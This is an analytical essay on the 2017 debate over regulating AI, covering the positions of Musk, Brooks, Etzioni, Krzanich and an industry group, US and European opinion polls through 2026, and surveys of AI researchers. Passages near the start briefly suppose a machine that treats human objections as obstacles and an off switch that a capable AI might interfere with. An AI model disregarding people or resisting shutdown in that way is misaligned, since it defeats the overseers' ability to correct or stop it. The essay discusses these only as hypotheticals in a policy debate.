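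Brooks (2017) addressed this kind of case in a September essay on his website, using the thought experiment of a machine whose only goal is to make paper clips and which turns everything it can reach into them. He said no such program could exist, because anything clever enough to subvert human society would understand the problems it was causing. But a machine could understand that people object without caring, and treat their objections as one more obstacle.

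Brady's complaint about how people debated the subject was better. When he doubted that human-level AI would be dangerous, people told him he did not understand how powerful it would be. He replied that nobody knew its limits because nobody knew how to build it, and that claims about it had become claims about magic, which no evidence could refute. But the same ignorance also undermines confident reassurance, including his own.

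Brooks's strongest argument was about the state of AI in 2017. He wrote that no program could understand a single page of computer code as well as a student one month into a first programming course. That was a fair reason to think that self-improving AI was not imminent, although language models made the comparison obsolete within a few years.

### "What would you regulate?"

Someone who accepted that AI was dangerous could still ask what a law against the danger would cover. In a question directed at Musk during a talk in Mumbai that summer, DJ Patil, a former White House chief data scientist, asked, "what will you regulate?" The Sociable's *'What Will You Regulate?'* (2017) reported Patil's argument that regulators know how to handle certain kinds of medical work because they can draw on bioethics, and that AI had no equivalent field.

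Brooks gave the most exact version of this challenge in December, in a post called *AI/ML Is Not Uniquely Powerful Enough To Need Controlling* (Brooks, 2017). He argued that a law is pointless if it changes nobody's behaviour, so anyone who wants to control AI research should name "one explicit change of behavior", say who would have to act differently, and explain how that would make the world safer. Brooks wrote that he had not seen anyone propose an explicit rule and had heard only "we must control it".

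Brooks did not name the people he was answering, but it is reasonable to apply his test to Musk. When Musk described a compulsory pause to the governors, he said who would have to act differently but not what a developer would have to show before resuming work. Without that, nobody can tell whether the rule would prevent a disaster or simply stop the work.

Brooks's challenge was also limited to laws on research and development, and he was happy to discuss rules for products. At MIT in July he had suggested that people "talk about regulation of the self-driving system on his Teslas", which would have applied to Musk's own company.

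Brian Krzanich, the chief executive of Intel, went much further at the Web Summit technology conference in November. "It would be too early to do any kind of regulation today", he said, as quoted in Verdict's *From the Influencers*. "What would you regulate around artificial intelligence today?" He added that AI was in its early stages and needed room to grow.

Krzanich's statement is the purest 2017 version of the "too early" objection and the easiest to answer. Federal agencies already regulated AI in medical devices and drones, and Intel was selling vision technology for self-driving cars, an obvious thing to regulate. Krzanich did not say what would have to happen before regulation was no longer too early, so the objection could be repeated indefinitely. *As EU cracks down on AI* (Jones, 2025) reports that in July 2025 Paddy Srinivasan, who ran the cloud company DigitalOcean, told a summit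 in Paris that companies still needed another three to five years to innovate.

Intel's own policy staff had already worked out several answers to Krzanich's question. In *Artificial Intelligence: The Public Policy Opportunity*, Intel (2017) told governments that "oversight by regulators will be essential for society to trust AI". The company recommended robust privacy laws and asked governments to decide which uses of AI must be explainable, to limit discrimination. Its other requests were mostly for help to the industry, such as research money, public data and test sites for self-driving cars. Still, a government that followed the paper would have been regulating AI, which is hard to reconcile with what Krzanich told the conference.

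### Rules for uses rather than research

Etzioni tried to supply the specific rules that critics said were missing. In the New York Times on 1 September, Etzioni (2017), in *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, proposed regulating the "tangible impact" of AI systems, such as the safety of self-driving cars, and leaving the field itself alone. He also thought that nobody should turn AI into weapons and that every system should have an "impregnable 'off switch'". Design World listed his three rules:

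- An AI system must obey all the laws that apply to its human operator.
- It must disclose that it is not human.
- It must not keep or reveal confidential information without explicit permission from the source.

In his October lecture, Etzioni explained that the first rule was about responsibility. If his AI car crashes into yours, he cannot escape blame by saying the car did it. The second rule was for bots that pass themselves off as people on social media, as many had around the 2016 election. He illustrated the third with the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner that maps its owner's home, and said its maker, iRobot, had considered selling the maps. He added a fourth rule, against bias, because a system that learns from past loan decisions can amplify the prejudice in them.

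He exempted research because he did not think anyone could define it clearly enough. AI moves fast, and the boundary between AI and ordinary computing is unclear, so a law on "AI research" would either fail to cover the intended work or cover a great deal of ordinary programming. A car or a toy is much easier to identify. This practical argument does not depend on whether the danger from advanced AI is real.

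However, the rules do very little about the danger Musk had described. Etzioni's first rule would make it illegal for Musk's imaginary share-trading AI to start a war, and somebody would be liable if it did, but Musk argued that acting after the harm would be too late. The off switch is more relevant, but safety researchers had listed how to build one that a very capable machine wouldn't interfere with as an unsolved problem, and legally requiring a switch wouldn't solve it.

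Other critics thought that Etzioni asked for too little. In *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, a letter that the New York Times did not print, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2017) argued that Etzioni's first two rules were good as far as they went. But he thought people could benefit from AI only by letting it know all about them, so the third rule would come under constant pressure. Etzioni had also written an article that summer with his father, the sociologist Amitai Etzioni. A reply in Issues in Science and Technology's *Eyes on AI* agreed with the Etzionis that fear of extinction did not justify regulating all AI development, but argued that somebody still needed to monitor scientific discoveries and decide which needed oversight. This position falls between Etzioni's and Musk's, and is close to the "insight" Musk was asking for by August.

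The industry's joint statement was more cautious. On 24 October the Information Technology Industry Council, a Washington trade association, published a set of AI policy principles. The council's members included Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google, Intel and Microsoft, according to Inside Privacy's *Information Technology Industry Council Releases Artificial Intelligence Principles Calling for Industry Responsibility*. The companies accepted a duty to design safe systems and reduce bias. They asked governments to look at existing policy tools first and to "use caution before adopting new laws, regulations, or taxes", as quoted by 9to5Mac.

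The headline *Washington told 'No AI regulation' by big IT vendors* (Flood, 2017) exaggerates ITI's position. ITI's statement warns against laws that "inadvertently or unnecessarily impede" responsible AI, and hardly anybody favours unnecessary impediments. The Obama White House had given similar advice the year before. But ITI's wording commits the companies to nothing, since they could call almost any particular law unnecessary. Dean Garfield, ITI's president, was open about the motive, telling Axios that the industry had learned "painful lessons" from staying out of earlier debates about new technology (MacRumors, *Industry Group Representing Apple and Google Releases AI Policy Principles*).

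### The panic cycle

On 17 April, three months before Musk spoke to the governors, Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, dismissed public concern about AI as a passing phase. *The Creeping Hysteria Over Artificial Intelligence* (Hagemann, 2017) discussed a new Morning Consult poll in which large majorities of both parties wanted national and international regulation of AI.

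He explained the result with the "panic cycle", a model that Daniel Castro and Alan McQuinn of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, another think tank, had developed to describe fears about privacy. It has four stages: people trust a new technology ("trusted beginnings"), fear of it grows quickly ("rising panic"), the fear fades ("deflating fears"), and people get used to the technology and forget that they were worried ("moving on"). Adam Thierer of the Mercatus Center placed AI in the second stage. Hagemann expected the fear to get worse before it subsided. He advised legislators to avoid apocalyptic language and not to answer "passing concerns" with burdensome rules.

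The poll results Hagemann quoted show that people wanted regulation, not that they were panicking. People also want lifts and restaurants to be regulated, without being hysterical about either. Hagemann guessed that the answers reflected worries about self-driving cars, privacy and jobs, but admitted that it would be "interesting—and illuminating" to know. Because he didn't know what people feared, he couldn't tell whether their fears were justified.

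A deeper problem with the model is that acceptance of a technology doesn't show that the original fear was groundless. He gave the camera, radio-frequency tags and the smartphone as technologies that people had come to accept, but fear can also fade because lawmakers dealt with the cause or because people gave up objecting. Regulation would have been a mistake only if the fear was groundless. The cycle also makes it too easy to dismiss justified alarm, since growing concern about a real danger would look just like stage two.

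### How the positions combined

Each of these speakers gave an answer to some of the questions in the table below, and their answers do not line up.

| Speaker (2017) | Danger to humanity | New rules for uses of AI | New rules for AI as such |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hagemann, April | Did not say | Avoid | Avoid |
| Walsh, July | Decades away | Start now | Did not say |
| Ford, July | Real but decades away | Address near-term risks; named no rules | Misplaced |
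| Etzioni, September | Science fiction | Yes | No |
| Brooks, September and December | Imaginary or very distant | Sensible | Name one that would change behaviour |
| Krzanich, November | Did not say | Too early | Too early |

Walsh is the clearest example of someone who rejected Musk's fear of AI but agreed with him about regulation. He told Discover that Musk was right about one thing, that governments should start regulating AI now. But Walsh wanted them to regulate "the stupid AI we have today", because of its biased algorithms, its heavy use of personal data, its effect on political debate and its use in weapons.

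Ford took the danger more seriously but reached the opposite conclusion, because he thought restricting AI would let China get ahead. Etzioni used the same argument in September against slowing AI down. The argument doesn't depend on timing, because a country that fears falling behind a rival will have the same reason not to regulate in ten years.

Etzioni also seems to have changed his emphasis over the summer. In July he told Discover that "AI needs regulation like the Pacific ocean needs global warming". Six weeks later he proposed rules in the New York Times. The July remark may have been about a new regulatory body for AI in general, which he rejected in the same answer. If so, the two statements are compatible. But a reader who saw only the July quotation would have thought he opposed all regulation.

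### Those who wanted to act early

Musk's allies also differed in what they asked for. Stephen Hawking, speaking at the same Web Summit as Krzanich, said that success in creating effective AI could be the biggest event in the history of civilisation, or the worst. "We just don't know," he said. Krzanich concluded that governments should leave AI alone because it was new and unfamiliar, whereas Hawking treated the uncertainty as the reason for concern. Their disagreement was partly about which mistake would be worse, so facts about AI alone could not settle it.

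The libertarian magazine Reason attacked Elon Musk's call to regulate AI. Its article *Elon Musk Is Wrong about Artificial Intelligence and the Precautionary Principle* treated that call as a case of the precautionary principle, the idea that whoever introduces something new must first show that it is safe.

On weapons, people who wanted early action had a specific demand. In August, Musk and more than 100 other leaders of robotics and AI companies, including DeepMind's co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, sent an open letter to the United Nations. Robohub's *Isaac Asimov's 3 laws of AI* (2017) described specialists from 26 countries calling for a ban on the development and use of autonomous weapons. In November, a coalition of AI researchers and campaigners released a fictional video about cheap killer drones. Stuart Russell presented it at a United Nations meeting in Geneva and warned that the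 technology it depicted already existed, according to Kumar (2017), in *FLI November, 2017 Newsletter*.

A ban on such weapons passes Brooks's test, since it names who must stop doing what, but he opposed it. He wrote in December that engineers could build swarms of killer drones without anything that counts as AI, just as they had built cruise missiles, so people should ban what the weapons do rather than the technology inside them. This is a sound objection to a ban on "AI in weapons", but not to a ban on weapons that choose and attack targets without a person deciding, because that ban already refers to what the weapon does.

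### What the speakers stood to gain

Nearly everyone in this argument had money or a career at stake. Facebook was one of Silicon Valley's largest investors in AI. Krzanich wrote in *Intel Invests $1 Billion in the AI Ecosystem* that Intel had put more than $1 billion into AI companies and hoped to be the industry's "platform of choice". Two months later, he called regulation premature. Brooks had co-founded two robot companies, iRobot and Rethink Robotics, according to WBUR's *'We Hardly Understand Anything'* (2016). Etzioni ran a research institute, which might have been severely harmed by rules on research but would hardly have been affected by rules on products.

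Musk had interests on both sides of the debate over regulation. The Register's *AI bots will kill us all!* (2017) listed him as chief executive of Tesla, SpaceX and Neuralink and as co-chairman of OpenAI, then a research laboratory devoted to developing safe AI. Strict rules might have slowed Tesla's self-driving software, while public alarm about unsafe AI made OpenAI's work look more necessary. The Sociable's writer found it "telling" that a competitive businessman would ask for regulation. It may have been, but a rule that slows every company does the least harm to one that is behind. GZERO Media's *OK doomer* (2023) noted that Musk kept issuing warnings while building a new AI company, xAI.

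These interests are a poor guide to what people said. Brooks praised Etzioni's rules, although one of them would have restricted what the company Brooks co-founded could do with its customers' floor plans. Google belonged to the trade body that urged caution about new laws in 2017. Google's stake in AI had not shrunk by January 2020, when its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said there was "no question" in his mind that AI needed regulation, according to PBS's *Google CEO calls for regulation of artificial intelligence*.

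Personal interests matter most when listeners have to take the speaker's word for something. According to *Elon Musk* (2017), a Space.com report, Musk told the governors that he had "exposure to the very cutting-edge AI" and that people should be very concerned. Companies kept much of their work secret, so nobody in the room could check, and it was reasonable to ask what he might gain by saying it. Listeners don't need to trust Brooks to test his challenge, because anyone can look for a proposed rule and see whether it would change what somebody does.

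## Opinion polls of the public

Three months before Musk spoke to the governors, a polling company asked Americans whether they wanted AI regulated, and a large majority did, Republicans as much as Democrats. Ducey's objection therefore seemed to put him at odds with most of his own party's supporters, although nearly half of the respondents had heard little or nothing about AI, and someone who supports regulation may be content to wait ten years for it. The strength of the polling evidence depends on who answered and exactly what the pollsters asked.

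### Morning Consult and the US Chamber of Commerce

On 11 April 2017, the polling company Morning Consult released the results of a poll in which it asked 2,200 American adults 39 questions about AI. Scherer (2017), in *Poll Shows Strong Support for AI Regulation*, thought it was perhaps the most wide-ranging public survey on the subject up to then. He reported that 71% supported national regulation of AI and 67% supported international regulation. On national regulation, 37% were strongly in favour, 4% were strongly against and 15% were not sure. Morning Consult probably conducted the interviews online between 30 March and 1 April, the dates given in its *National Tracking Poll #170401* (2017), which reports registered voters' answers from the same numbered poll.

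Support for national regulation hardly varied with party, income or education. It was 74% among Republicans and 73% among Democrats, 69% among people earning under $50,000 a year and 65% among those earning over $100,000, and 70% among people without a degree and 74% among college graduates. Women (75%) were somewhat more supportive than men (67%).

Scherer's account of the poll puts independents' support for national regulation at 62%, but the write-up that Hagemann quoted puts it at 65% and gives 62% as their support for international regulation. The 65% figure fits the published totals better. Support for international regulation was 69% among Democrats, 71% among Republicans, 62% among independents and 67% overall. If the two parties were about equally represented, independents must have made up between 31% and 44% of the sample. With that many independents, 62% support among them for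 national regulation would give an overall figure of between 68% and 70%, whereas 65% would give 70% or 71%. Morning Consult reported 71%. Scherer most likely copied the international figure by mistake. Either way, a clear majority of independents supported national regulation.

Opinion was far more divided on everything else. The same share (39%) wanted to increase reliance on AI as wanted to decrease it, and 41% thought AI safe against 38% who thought it unsafe. Most were comfortable with an AI cleaning the house (61%, against 31% uncomfortable), but not with one driving a car (28% and 67%) or performing surgery (22% and 69%). Scherer was surprised that 70% were uncomfortable with an AI flying an aeroplane, since airliners had used autopilots for decades.

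These answers are evidence against Hagemann's view that the 71% who wanted regulation were panicking. If 41% thought AI was safe, at least 12% must have thought it safe and still wanted it regulated.

On 4 October the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2017), the main American business lobby, published another poll it had commissioned from Morning Consult. More than half of the respondents knew "not much" or "nothing at all" about AI, though 68% expected it to be at least somewhat common within five years. The poll asked about regulation separately for six fields, including health, finance, manufacturing and agriculture. Depending on the field, between 27% and 31% wanted the government to be "somewhat involved" in regulating AI, and between 21% and 29% wanted it "very involved". The combined share for each field was therefore somewhere between 48% and 60%, well below the 71% in the earlier Morning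 Consult poll.

The same company had polled the same country six months earlier, so the wording is a more likely cause of the gap than a change in public opinion. Someone asked about "AI" alone may think of a killer robot, but may think of a tractor when asked about AI in agriculture. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce gave no sample size in its article, so readers cannot calculate a margin of error from it. The Chamber concluded that the public needed more education about AI, and warned that governments often regulate too much because they misunderstand a technology. That assumes people want less regulation once they know more. Scherer suspected the same but could not test it, because Morning Consult did not publish support for regulation broken down by how much people had heard about AI.

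### Pew on jobs and driverless cars

A survey by the non-partisan Pew Research Center allows a partial test. *Automation in Everyday Life* (Smith and Anderson, 2017) reported the answers of 4,135 US adults, whom Pew surveyed between 1 and 15 May. Pew had recruited them through random telephone calls, and gave anyone without internet access a tablet and a connection.

Smith and Anderson asked respondents about particular situations rather than about "AI" in general. In the first, advanced robots and computers could do most of the jobs that people do today. Asked about this prospect for society, 72% of respondents were worried and 33% were enthusiastic. These were separate questions, and some people were both. While 25% were very worried, only 6% were very enthusiastic.

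Most Americans disagreed with Mnuchin, who had put the loss of American jobs to AI 50 to 100 years away. About 77% thought it likely that machines would replace most fast-food workers in their own lifetimes, and 76% expected much worse inequality if machines could do most jobs. They apparently expected automation to affect other people more than themselves, since only 30% of workers thought it likely that machines would mostly do their own job in their lifetimes, and only 7% thought it very likely.

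People who had heard more about machines taking over jobs were more enthusiastic but no less worried, so knowledge did not seem to calm them. Among those who had heard a lot, 47% were enthusiastic, compared with 18% of those who had heard nothing. But 76% of the first group were worried, slightly more than the 69% in the second. This doesn't support Scherer and the Chamber, but it doesn't refute them either, because people can worry without wanting rules.

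Smith and Anderson also asked about specific policies, most of which proved popular.

| Proposal | Favour | Strongly favour |
|---|---|---|
| *If machines can do most human jobs* | | |
| Limit them mostly to dangerous or unhealthy jobs | 85% | 47% |
| Guarantee every American a basic income | 60% | 31% |
| Pay people to do tasks that machines could do faster or more cheaply | 58% | 21% |
| *For driverless vehicles* | | |
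| Require a person in the driver's seat who can take over | 87% | 53% |
| Require dedicated lanes | 83% | 47% |
| Keep them away from certain areas, such as schools | 69% | 34% |

The questions about jobs asked what the government should do if machines become able to do most human work, so Ducey could have agreed with the respondents and still opposed any rule in 2017. The questions about driverless vehicles are better evidence against the "too early" objection. Nobody could yet buy such a vehicle, but 94% of respondents had heard of the effort to build them, and large majorities wanted rules with specific requirements. These answers are the closest the 2017 polls come to measuring support for proactive regulation, though they concern road accidents and not human extinction.

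Education made almost no difference to support for "regulation" in the Morning Consult poll, but it made a large difference when people were asked about a specific rule. Smith and Anderson asked whether there should be limits on how many jobs businesses can give to machines, even if the machines are better and cheaper. Limits were supported by 70% of people with no more than a high-school diploma, compared with 41% of those with a four-year college degree. The executives, officials and researchers who argued about AI in 2017 were nearly all graduates, so their reluctance to restrict automation was probably closer to the opinion of other graduates than to that of the country as a whole.

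### Europe, and the European question in America

In March 2017 the European Commission interviewed about 28,000 people face to face for Eurobarometer, its regular survey of residents in every EU country. Of these, 61% had a positive view of robots and AI, down from 64% in 2014 and 70% in 2012. The two earlier surveys had asked only about robots, so the decline may reflect the addition of AI to the question as well as a real loss of enthusiasm. Men were more positive than women, by 67% to 54%. Among people who had trouble paying their bills most of the time, 40% had a negative view, compared with 27% of those who almost never did.

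In the most often quoted Eurobarometer result, 88% of respondents agreed that robots and AI "require careful management" and 7% disagreed. Yet fewer than half of EU residents had heard, read or seen anything about AI in the previous year.

For *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*, Zhang and Dafoe (2019) of the University of Oxford put the same statement to 2,000 US adults. The polling firm YouGov carried out the survey for them from 6 to 14 June 2018. Each person randomly received one of three versions of the statement, about "AI and robots", AI alone or robots alone. On average 82% agreed and 6% disagreed, and the version made no detectable difference. Americans agreed a little less often than Europeans, partly because more of them answered "don't know".

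The random assignment shows that people did not see AI as more or less in need of management than robots, but it cannot show that they wanted regulation. "Careful management" could mean a law or a competent company with a good safety department, and hardly anyone would oppose careful management. Krzanich could have agreed with the statement while telling a conference that any regulation would be too early.

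Zhang and Dafoe also asked how important it was for governments and technology companies to manage each of 13 AI governance problems carefully. Respondents considered all 13 important. The four they rated highest on importance and likelihood combined were AI-assisted surveillance, fake and harmful content online, AI cyber attacks and data privacy. All four concern what people might do with AI and could arise without a machine escaping control. These concerns were closer to those of Toby Walsh, who wanted rules for "the stupid AI we have today", than to Musk's.

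Americans were also unsure whom to trust to develop and manage AI. Half had at least a fair amount of confidence in university researchers to develop it in the public interest, and 49% had that much confidence in the US military. They trusted technology companies to manage AI more than they trusted the federal or state governments, except for Facebook, which came last. People can want rules and still expect the government to write bad ones, so a politician who proposed an AI regulator could not count on the backing of the 71% who supported regulation.

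On the most extreme harms, Zhang and Dafoe asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person does today. This is a lower bar than the one in most surveys of researchers. The median respondent gave such machines a 54% chance of arriving by 2028. Asked what they would mean for humanity, 12% chose "extremely bad" and 22% "on balance bad", while 21% expected them to be good on balance and 5% extremely good. Pessimists therefore outnumbered optimists by 34% to 26%. The "extremely bad" answer mentioned possible human extinction, so about one American in eight took seriously the kind of outcome that Musk had described to the governors.

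### How large the sampling error is

Pollsters usually publish a margin of error, which accounts for chance differences between one sample and another. For a random sample, the usual margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share who gave a particular answer and n is the number of people asked. For the 71% in the Morning Consult poll, that is 1.96 × √(0.71 × 0.29 / 2,200), or about 1.9 percentage points. About 95% of random samples of that size would come within 1.9 points of the true figure. The margin is widest, at 2.1 points, when opinion divides evenly.

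This formula understates the margin of error in real surveys. Some groups answer less often than others, so pollsters give their answers extra weight, and a weighted sample is less precise than a plain random sample of the same size. The formula gives a margin of 1.5 points for Pew's 4,135 respondents, but Smith and Anderson reported 2.6, the margin for a plain random sample of about 1,400 people. Morning Consult reported a margin of 2 points for 1,995 voters, which is roughly what the formula gives and so seems to include little or no adjustment for weighting. If weighting reduced the poll's precision as much as it reduced Pew's, the true margin on the 71% would be a little over 3 points.

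The margin of error is also valid only if the people who answered resemble those who did not. Only 2.6% of the people Pew originally tried to reach answered the May 2017 survey; others refused the first telephone interview, declined to join the panel or dropped out. Weighting can correct for differences in age, sex or education, but not for a greater interest in answering questions about technology. Online pollsters such as Morning Consult commonly draw on people who have signed up to take surveys. These people are not a random sample, so the formula for the margin of error is only a rough guide.

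These errors could not bring the 71% below half, because they would have to be ten times larger than the published margin. The serious doubts about the figure concern what people meant by their answers.

### What people meant by their answers

In the same Morning Consult poll, conducted in April 2017, 50% of American adults agreed that AI was "humanity's greatest existential threat" and 31% disagreed. Taken literally, agreeing means ranking AI above nuclear war. Only 38% called AI unsafe, so at least 12% agreed with the statement without calling AI unsafe, which is hard to explain if they were considering the wording carefully.

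In survey research, acquiescence is the habit of agreeing with whatever statement an interviewer reads out. It is most common among people with no settled opinion. People who agreed with a dramatic statement about AI may have been expressing only a general unease, and the statement included no other threat they could choose instead.

Zhang and Dafoe compared public views of AI with views of other global risks. Each respondent considered five risks from a list of 15 and rated how likely each was in the next ten years and how much damage it would do. According to *General attitudes toward AI*, a chapter of their report from the Center for the Governance of AI, respondents rated the harmful effects of AI among the less likely and less damaging risks, close to those of synthetic biology. They thought natural disasters, cyber attacks and extreme weather were more likely, and weapons of mass destruction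 more damaging.

The ten-year limit may explain some of the difference, since a person can think AI is the greatest threat and still not expect it to cause a disaster until 2060. The limit doesn't explain all of the difference, though, because these respondents also expected high-level machine intelligence within about ten years. The comparison of risks is the better guide to how AI ranked among people's fears, but its numbers shouldn't be taken literally. On average, respondents rated every risk so likely that their answers imply about eight of the 15 disasters would happen by 2028.

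Pew's results contain a similar puzzle. While 85% of respondents favoured limiting machines mostly to dangerous and unhealthy jobs, only 58% thought there should be limits on how many jobs businesses can replace, and 41% thought businesses were justified in replacing them. The first policy is much stricter, since it would keep machines out of nearly every office and shop in the country. At least a quarter of respondents must have favoured it and also said that businesses were justified in replacing workers. The most likely reason is that the question behind the 85% mentioned no drawback, while the other question included an argument against limits, that machines may do the work better and at lower cost. As far as Scherer reports them, Morning Consult's questions also lacked a counter-argument, so the 71% may have the same weakness as the 85%.

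Some answers were odd. Morning Consult asked whether certain statements made people more or less likely to support further AI research. 31% said they were more likely to support it given the statement that robots can cause mass unemployment, which seemed to baffle Scherer, and 22% said the same about the statement that machines may become smart enough to control humans. A few may have reasoned that a dangerous technology needs more study, which was the position of the 2015 open letter. Others probably went through the long list of statements without much thought.

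Many people were also forming an opinion as they answered. Pew described computer programs that rank job applicants and hire the best without human involvement, and 57% of respondents had never heard of the idea. Nearly all of them still said how worried they were, because the four answers ranged from "very" to "not at all", with no option for people who had no view. When Zhang and Dafoe asked whether people supported developing AI, they included such options, and 28% chose the neutral answer and 10% said they did not know. This difference in format matters when comparing the public with its representatives. The 74% of Republicans who wanted national regulation in 2017 look far keener than the 43% of Republican local officials whom Hatz and colleagues found in agreement in 2022, but the officials could choose a neutral answer and the public may not have had that option.

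Morning Consult defined AI for respondents as the science of making intelligent machines for computing tasks that normally require human intelligence, then asked about reliance on it. Scherer recognised the definition as his own and admitted that it was circular. Supplying a definition is fair to people who have never heard of AI, but they then react to the pollster's wording, and "intelligent machines" may make them think of robots more readily than spam filters.

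Zhang and Dafoe asked part of their sample which of ten products used AI, without defining the term. More than half picked driverless cars, social robots and virtual assistants. Most did not pick Google Search, Google Translate or Netflix recommendations, though all three used AI. A good part of the public therefore favoured regulating AI without realising that this might include Google Search.

Scherer thought that support for regulation was broad but not deep. He underestimated how strongly people felt, since those strongly in favour outnumbered those strongly against by about nine to one. He had better grounds for doubting that AI would become a campaign issue. A voter may strongly support a rule and never think about it again, and AI's low ranking among the 15 global risks suggests that most people had more pressing worries. In 2017 a governor could disagree with 71% of the public about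 AI and expect no political consequences.

### How opinion compares in 2024 to 2026

By the middle of the 2020s nearly all Americans had heard of AI. In April 2017, 21% had heard "nothing at all" about it. The share was 4% in a questionnaire that the Program for Public Consultation (2024), a research group at the University of Maryland, published in March 2024. It was still 4% in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey of 1,330 adults between 17 February and 20 March 2026. This comparison is fairly safe because "nothing at all" means the same on every scale.

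In March 2026, 19% of adults said they knew hardly anything about AI, up slightly from 17% a year earlier (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026).

Support for regulation has not collapsed as people have got to know AI, which suggests that it did not come mainly from ignorance in 2017. In the Annenberg survey, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, 26% said about the right amount and 8% said too much. So far, this evidence is against Hagemann's prediction that the "anti-AI frenzy" would pass, although he could reply that AI has changed so much since 2017 that people are now reacting to a new technology.

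The drop from 71% to 65% does not show that support fell, because the two polls asked different questions. Annenberg asked people to judge what the government had done, so a person who wants regulation and is satisfied with the existing rules would answer "about the right amount". Few other poll questions have been repeated with the same wording either.

| Subject | 2017 or 2018 | 2024 to 2026 | Comparable? |
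|---|---|---|---|
| Heard "nothing at all" about AI (US) | 21% | 4% | Yes |
| Robots and AI require careful management (EU) | 88% | 84% | Partly, because the later survey was about AI at work |
| Government regulation (US) | 71% support it | 58% want it "strict" | No |
| Danger to humanity (US) | 50% agree AI is the "greatest existential threat" | 56% worry AI will threaten humanity's future | No |

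The European figure of 84% comes from a 2024 Eurobarometer on AI and the future of work. The two later American figures date from April 2025. A University of Massachusetts Amherst poll, listed in Voice of the People's *Artificial Intelligence*, found 58% agreeing that government should "strictly" regulate AI, 17% disagreeing and 24% choosing neither. Some supporters of regulation would not agree to "strictly", and others would choose the neutral answer, so the 58% could easily reflect the same underlying opinion as the 71%. The figure of 56% who worry about humanity's future comes from the Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, an article by the pollsters. People can worry about a threat without thinking it the greatest of all, so the 56% does not show that fear of extinction has grown since 2017.

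Democrats and Republicans no longer agree as closely as they did. In the Annenberg survey, 77% of Democrats but only 53% of Republicans said that the government had done too little. In a Vanderbilt University poll from the same month, more Republicans (61%) than Democrats (56%) favoured regulating AI, as reported in Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026). Both results can be right. With Donald Trump in the White House, saying that the government had done too little also meant criticising a Republican president, which gave Republicans a reason unrelated to AI to avoid that answer. In each of these polls, a majority of Republicans favoured regulation or more of it.

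Doubts about the regulator have also lasted. Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, reported that 44% of US adults trusted their country at least somewhat to regulate AI effectively, while 47% had little or no trust. In the Annenberg survey, 52% chose the federal government as the regulator, 15% chose the states, and a third were unsure.

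The most direct evidence on timing is also recent. In surveys by the University of Maryland, people read a briefing and arguments on both sides before they answer. This partly avoids the problem of opinions formed on the spot, but the organisers still choose the arguments. The university's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that the arguments for regulation, including one for acting before harm occurs, persuaded between 77% and 84% of respondents, more than the arguments against. Some 79% favoured requiring AI systems to pass government tests before people may use them, compared with 81% in 2024. This requirement is close to the compulsory pause Musk described to the governors, and it passes Brooks's test. No pollster seems to have put such a proposal to the public in 2017, so nobody can say whether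 people would have thought it too early then.

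## Surveys of AI researchers

By mid-2017, AI researchers had answered at least four surveys about advanced AI. Most thought it was a long way off, but far fewer dismissed its danger. The poll that seemed to show otherwise did not include a question about danger. Researchers' views mattered to the debate over regulation because few members of the public had studied AI, so anyone who thought it too early for rules could answer a public opinion poll by claiming that experts considered advanced AI distant and its danger fanciful.

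### Etzioni's poll of AAAI fellows

In September 2016 Oren Etzioni published an article in MIT Technology Review with the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He had asked fellows of the AAAI, whom the society honours for their research, when superintelligence (AI far smarter than people) would arrive. *Etzioni 2016 survey*, a page by the research group AI Impacts, reports that 80 fellows replied, 41% of those asked. None expected superintelligence within 10 years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% expected it in more than 25 years, and 25% thought it would never arrive.

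Etzioni was disputing an earlier, gloomier survey, which Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. Four groups of experts had answered its questionnaire in 2012 and 2013. The median respondent gave an even chance of human-level AI by 2040 to 2050. Respondents expected superintelligence to follow within another 30 years, and they put the chance of a bad outcome for humanity at about one in three.

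The two sets of dates hardly conflict. Somebody who expected human-level AI in 2045 and superintelligence some years later would have chosen "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey. Stuart Russell chose that answer and was annoyed to be counted among the unworried. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Dafoe and Russell pointed out that Etzioni had asked only when superintelligence would arrive, then called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and inferred that his respondents saw no threat. By that logic, they wrote, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. Müller and Bostrom did ask about the outcome, and more than half of the highly cited researchers who answered them gave a chance of 15% or more that it would be bad or extremely bad.

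In his response of 2 November 2016, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and agreed that the press had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He did not defend the inference that superintelligence is no threat because it is far off. He had little reason to, since he told Inverse that dangerous AI was "a reasonable thing to think about" over 50 or 100 years. Although the sample was small, the poll is still decent evidence that senior researchers did not expect superintelligence by 2026.

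### The 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers

A much larger survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), appeared in May 2017, two months before the governors met. Dafoe was one of its five authors. They wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at either of two leading conferences on machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from examples, and 352 (21%) replied in May and June 2016.

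Grace and colleagues asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which they said would exist once "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This is a very demanding standard. Müller and Bostrom had asked only about a machine that could do most human professions as well as a typical person, so we would expect Grace and colleagues' respondents to give later dates.

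Each researcher gave three points, such as the years by which the chance of arrival would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's points and used the mean of the curves as the group's forecast. That forecast gave a 10% chance of arrival within 9 years and a 50% chance within 45 years, or by 2061.

The average doesn't show how much respondents disagreed. A 10% chance by 2025 could mean that everyone thought it unlikely, or that a few people thought it likely and the rest thought it impossible. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that fitting and averaging the forecasts both involve judgement calls, so the 2061 figure depends partly on the method.

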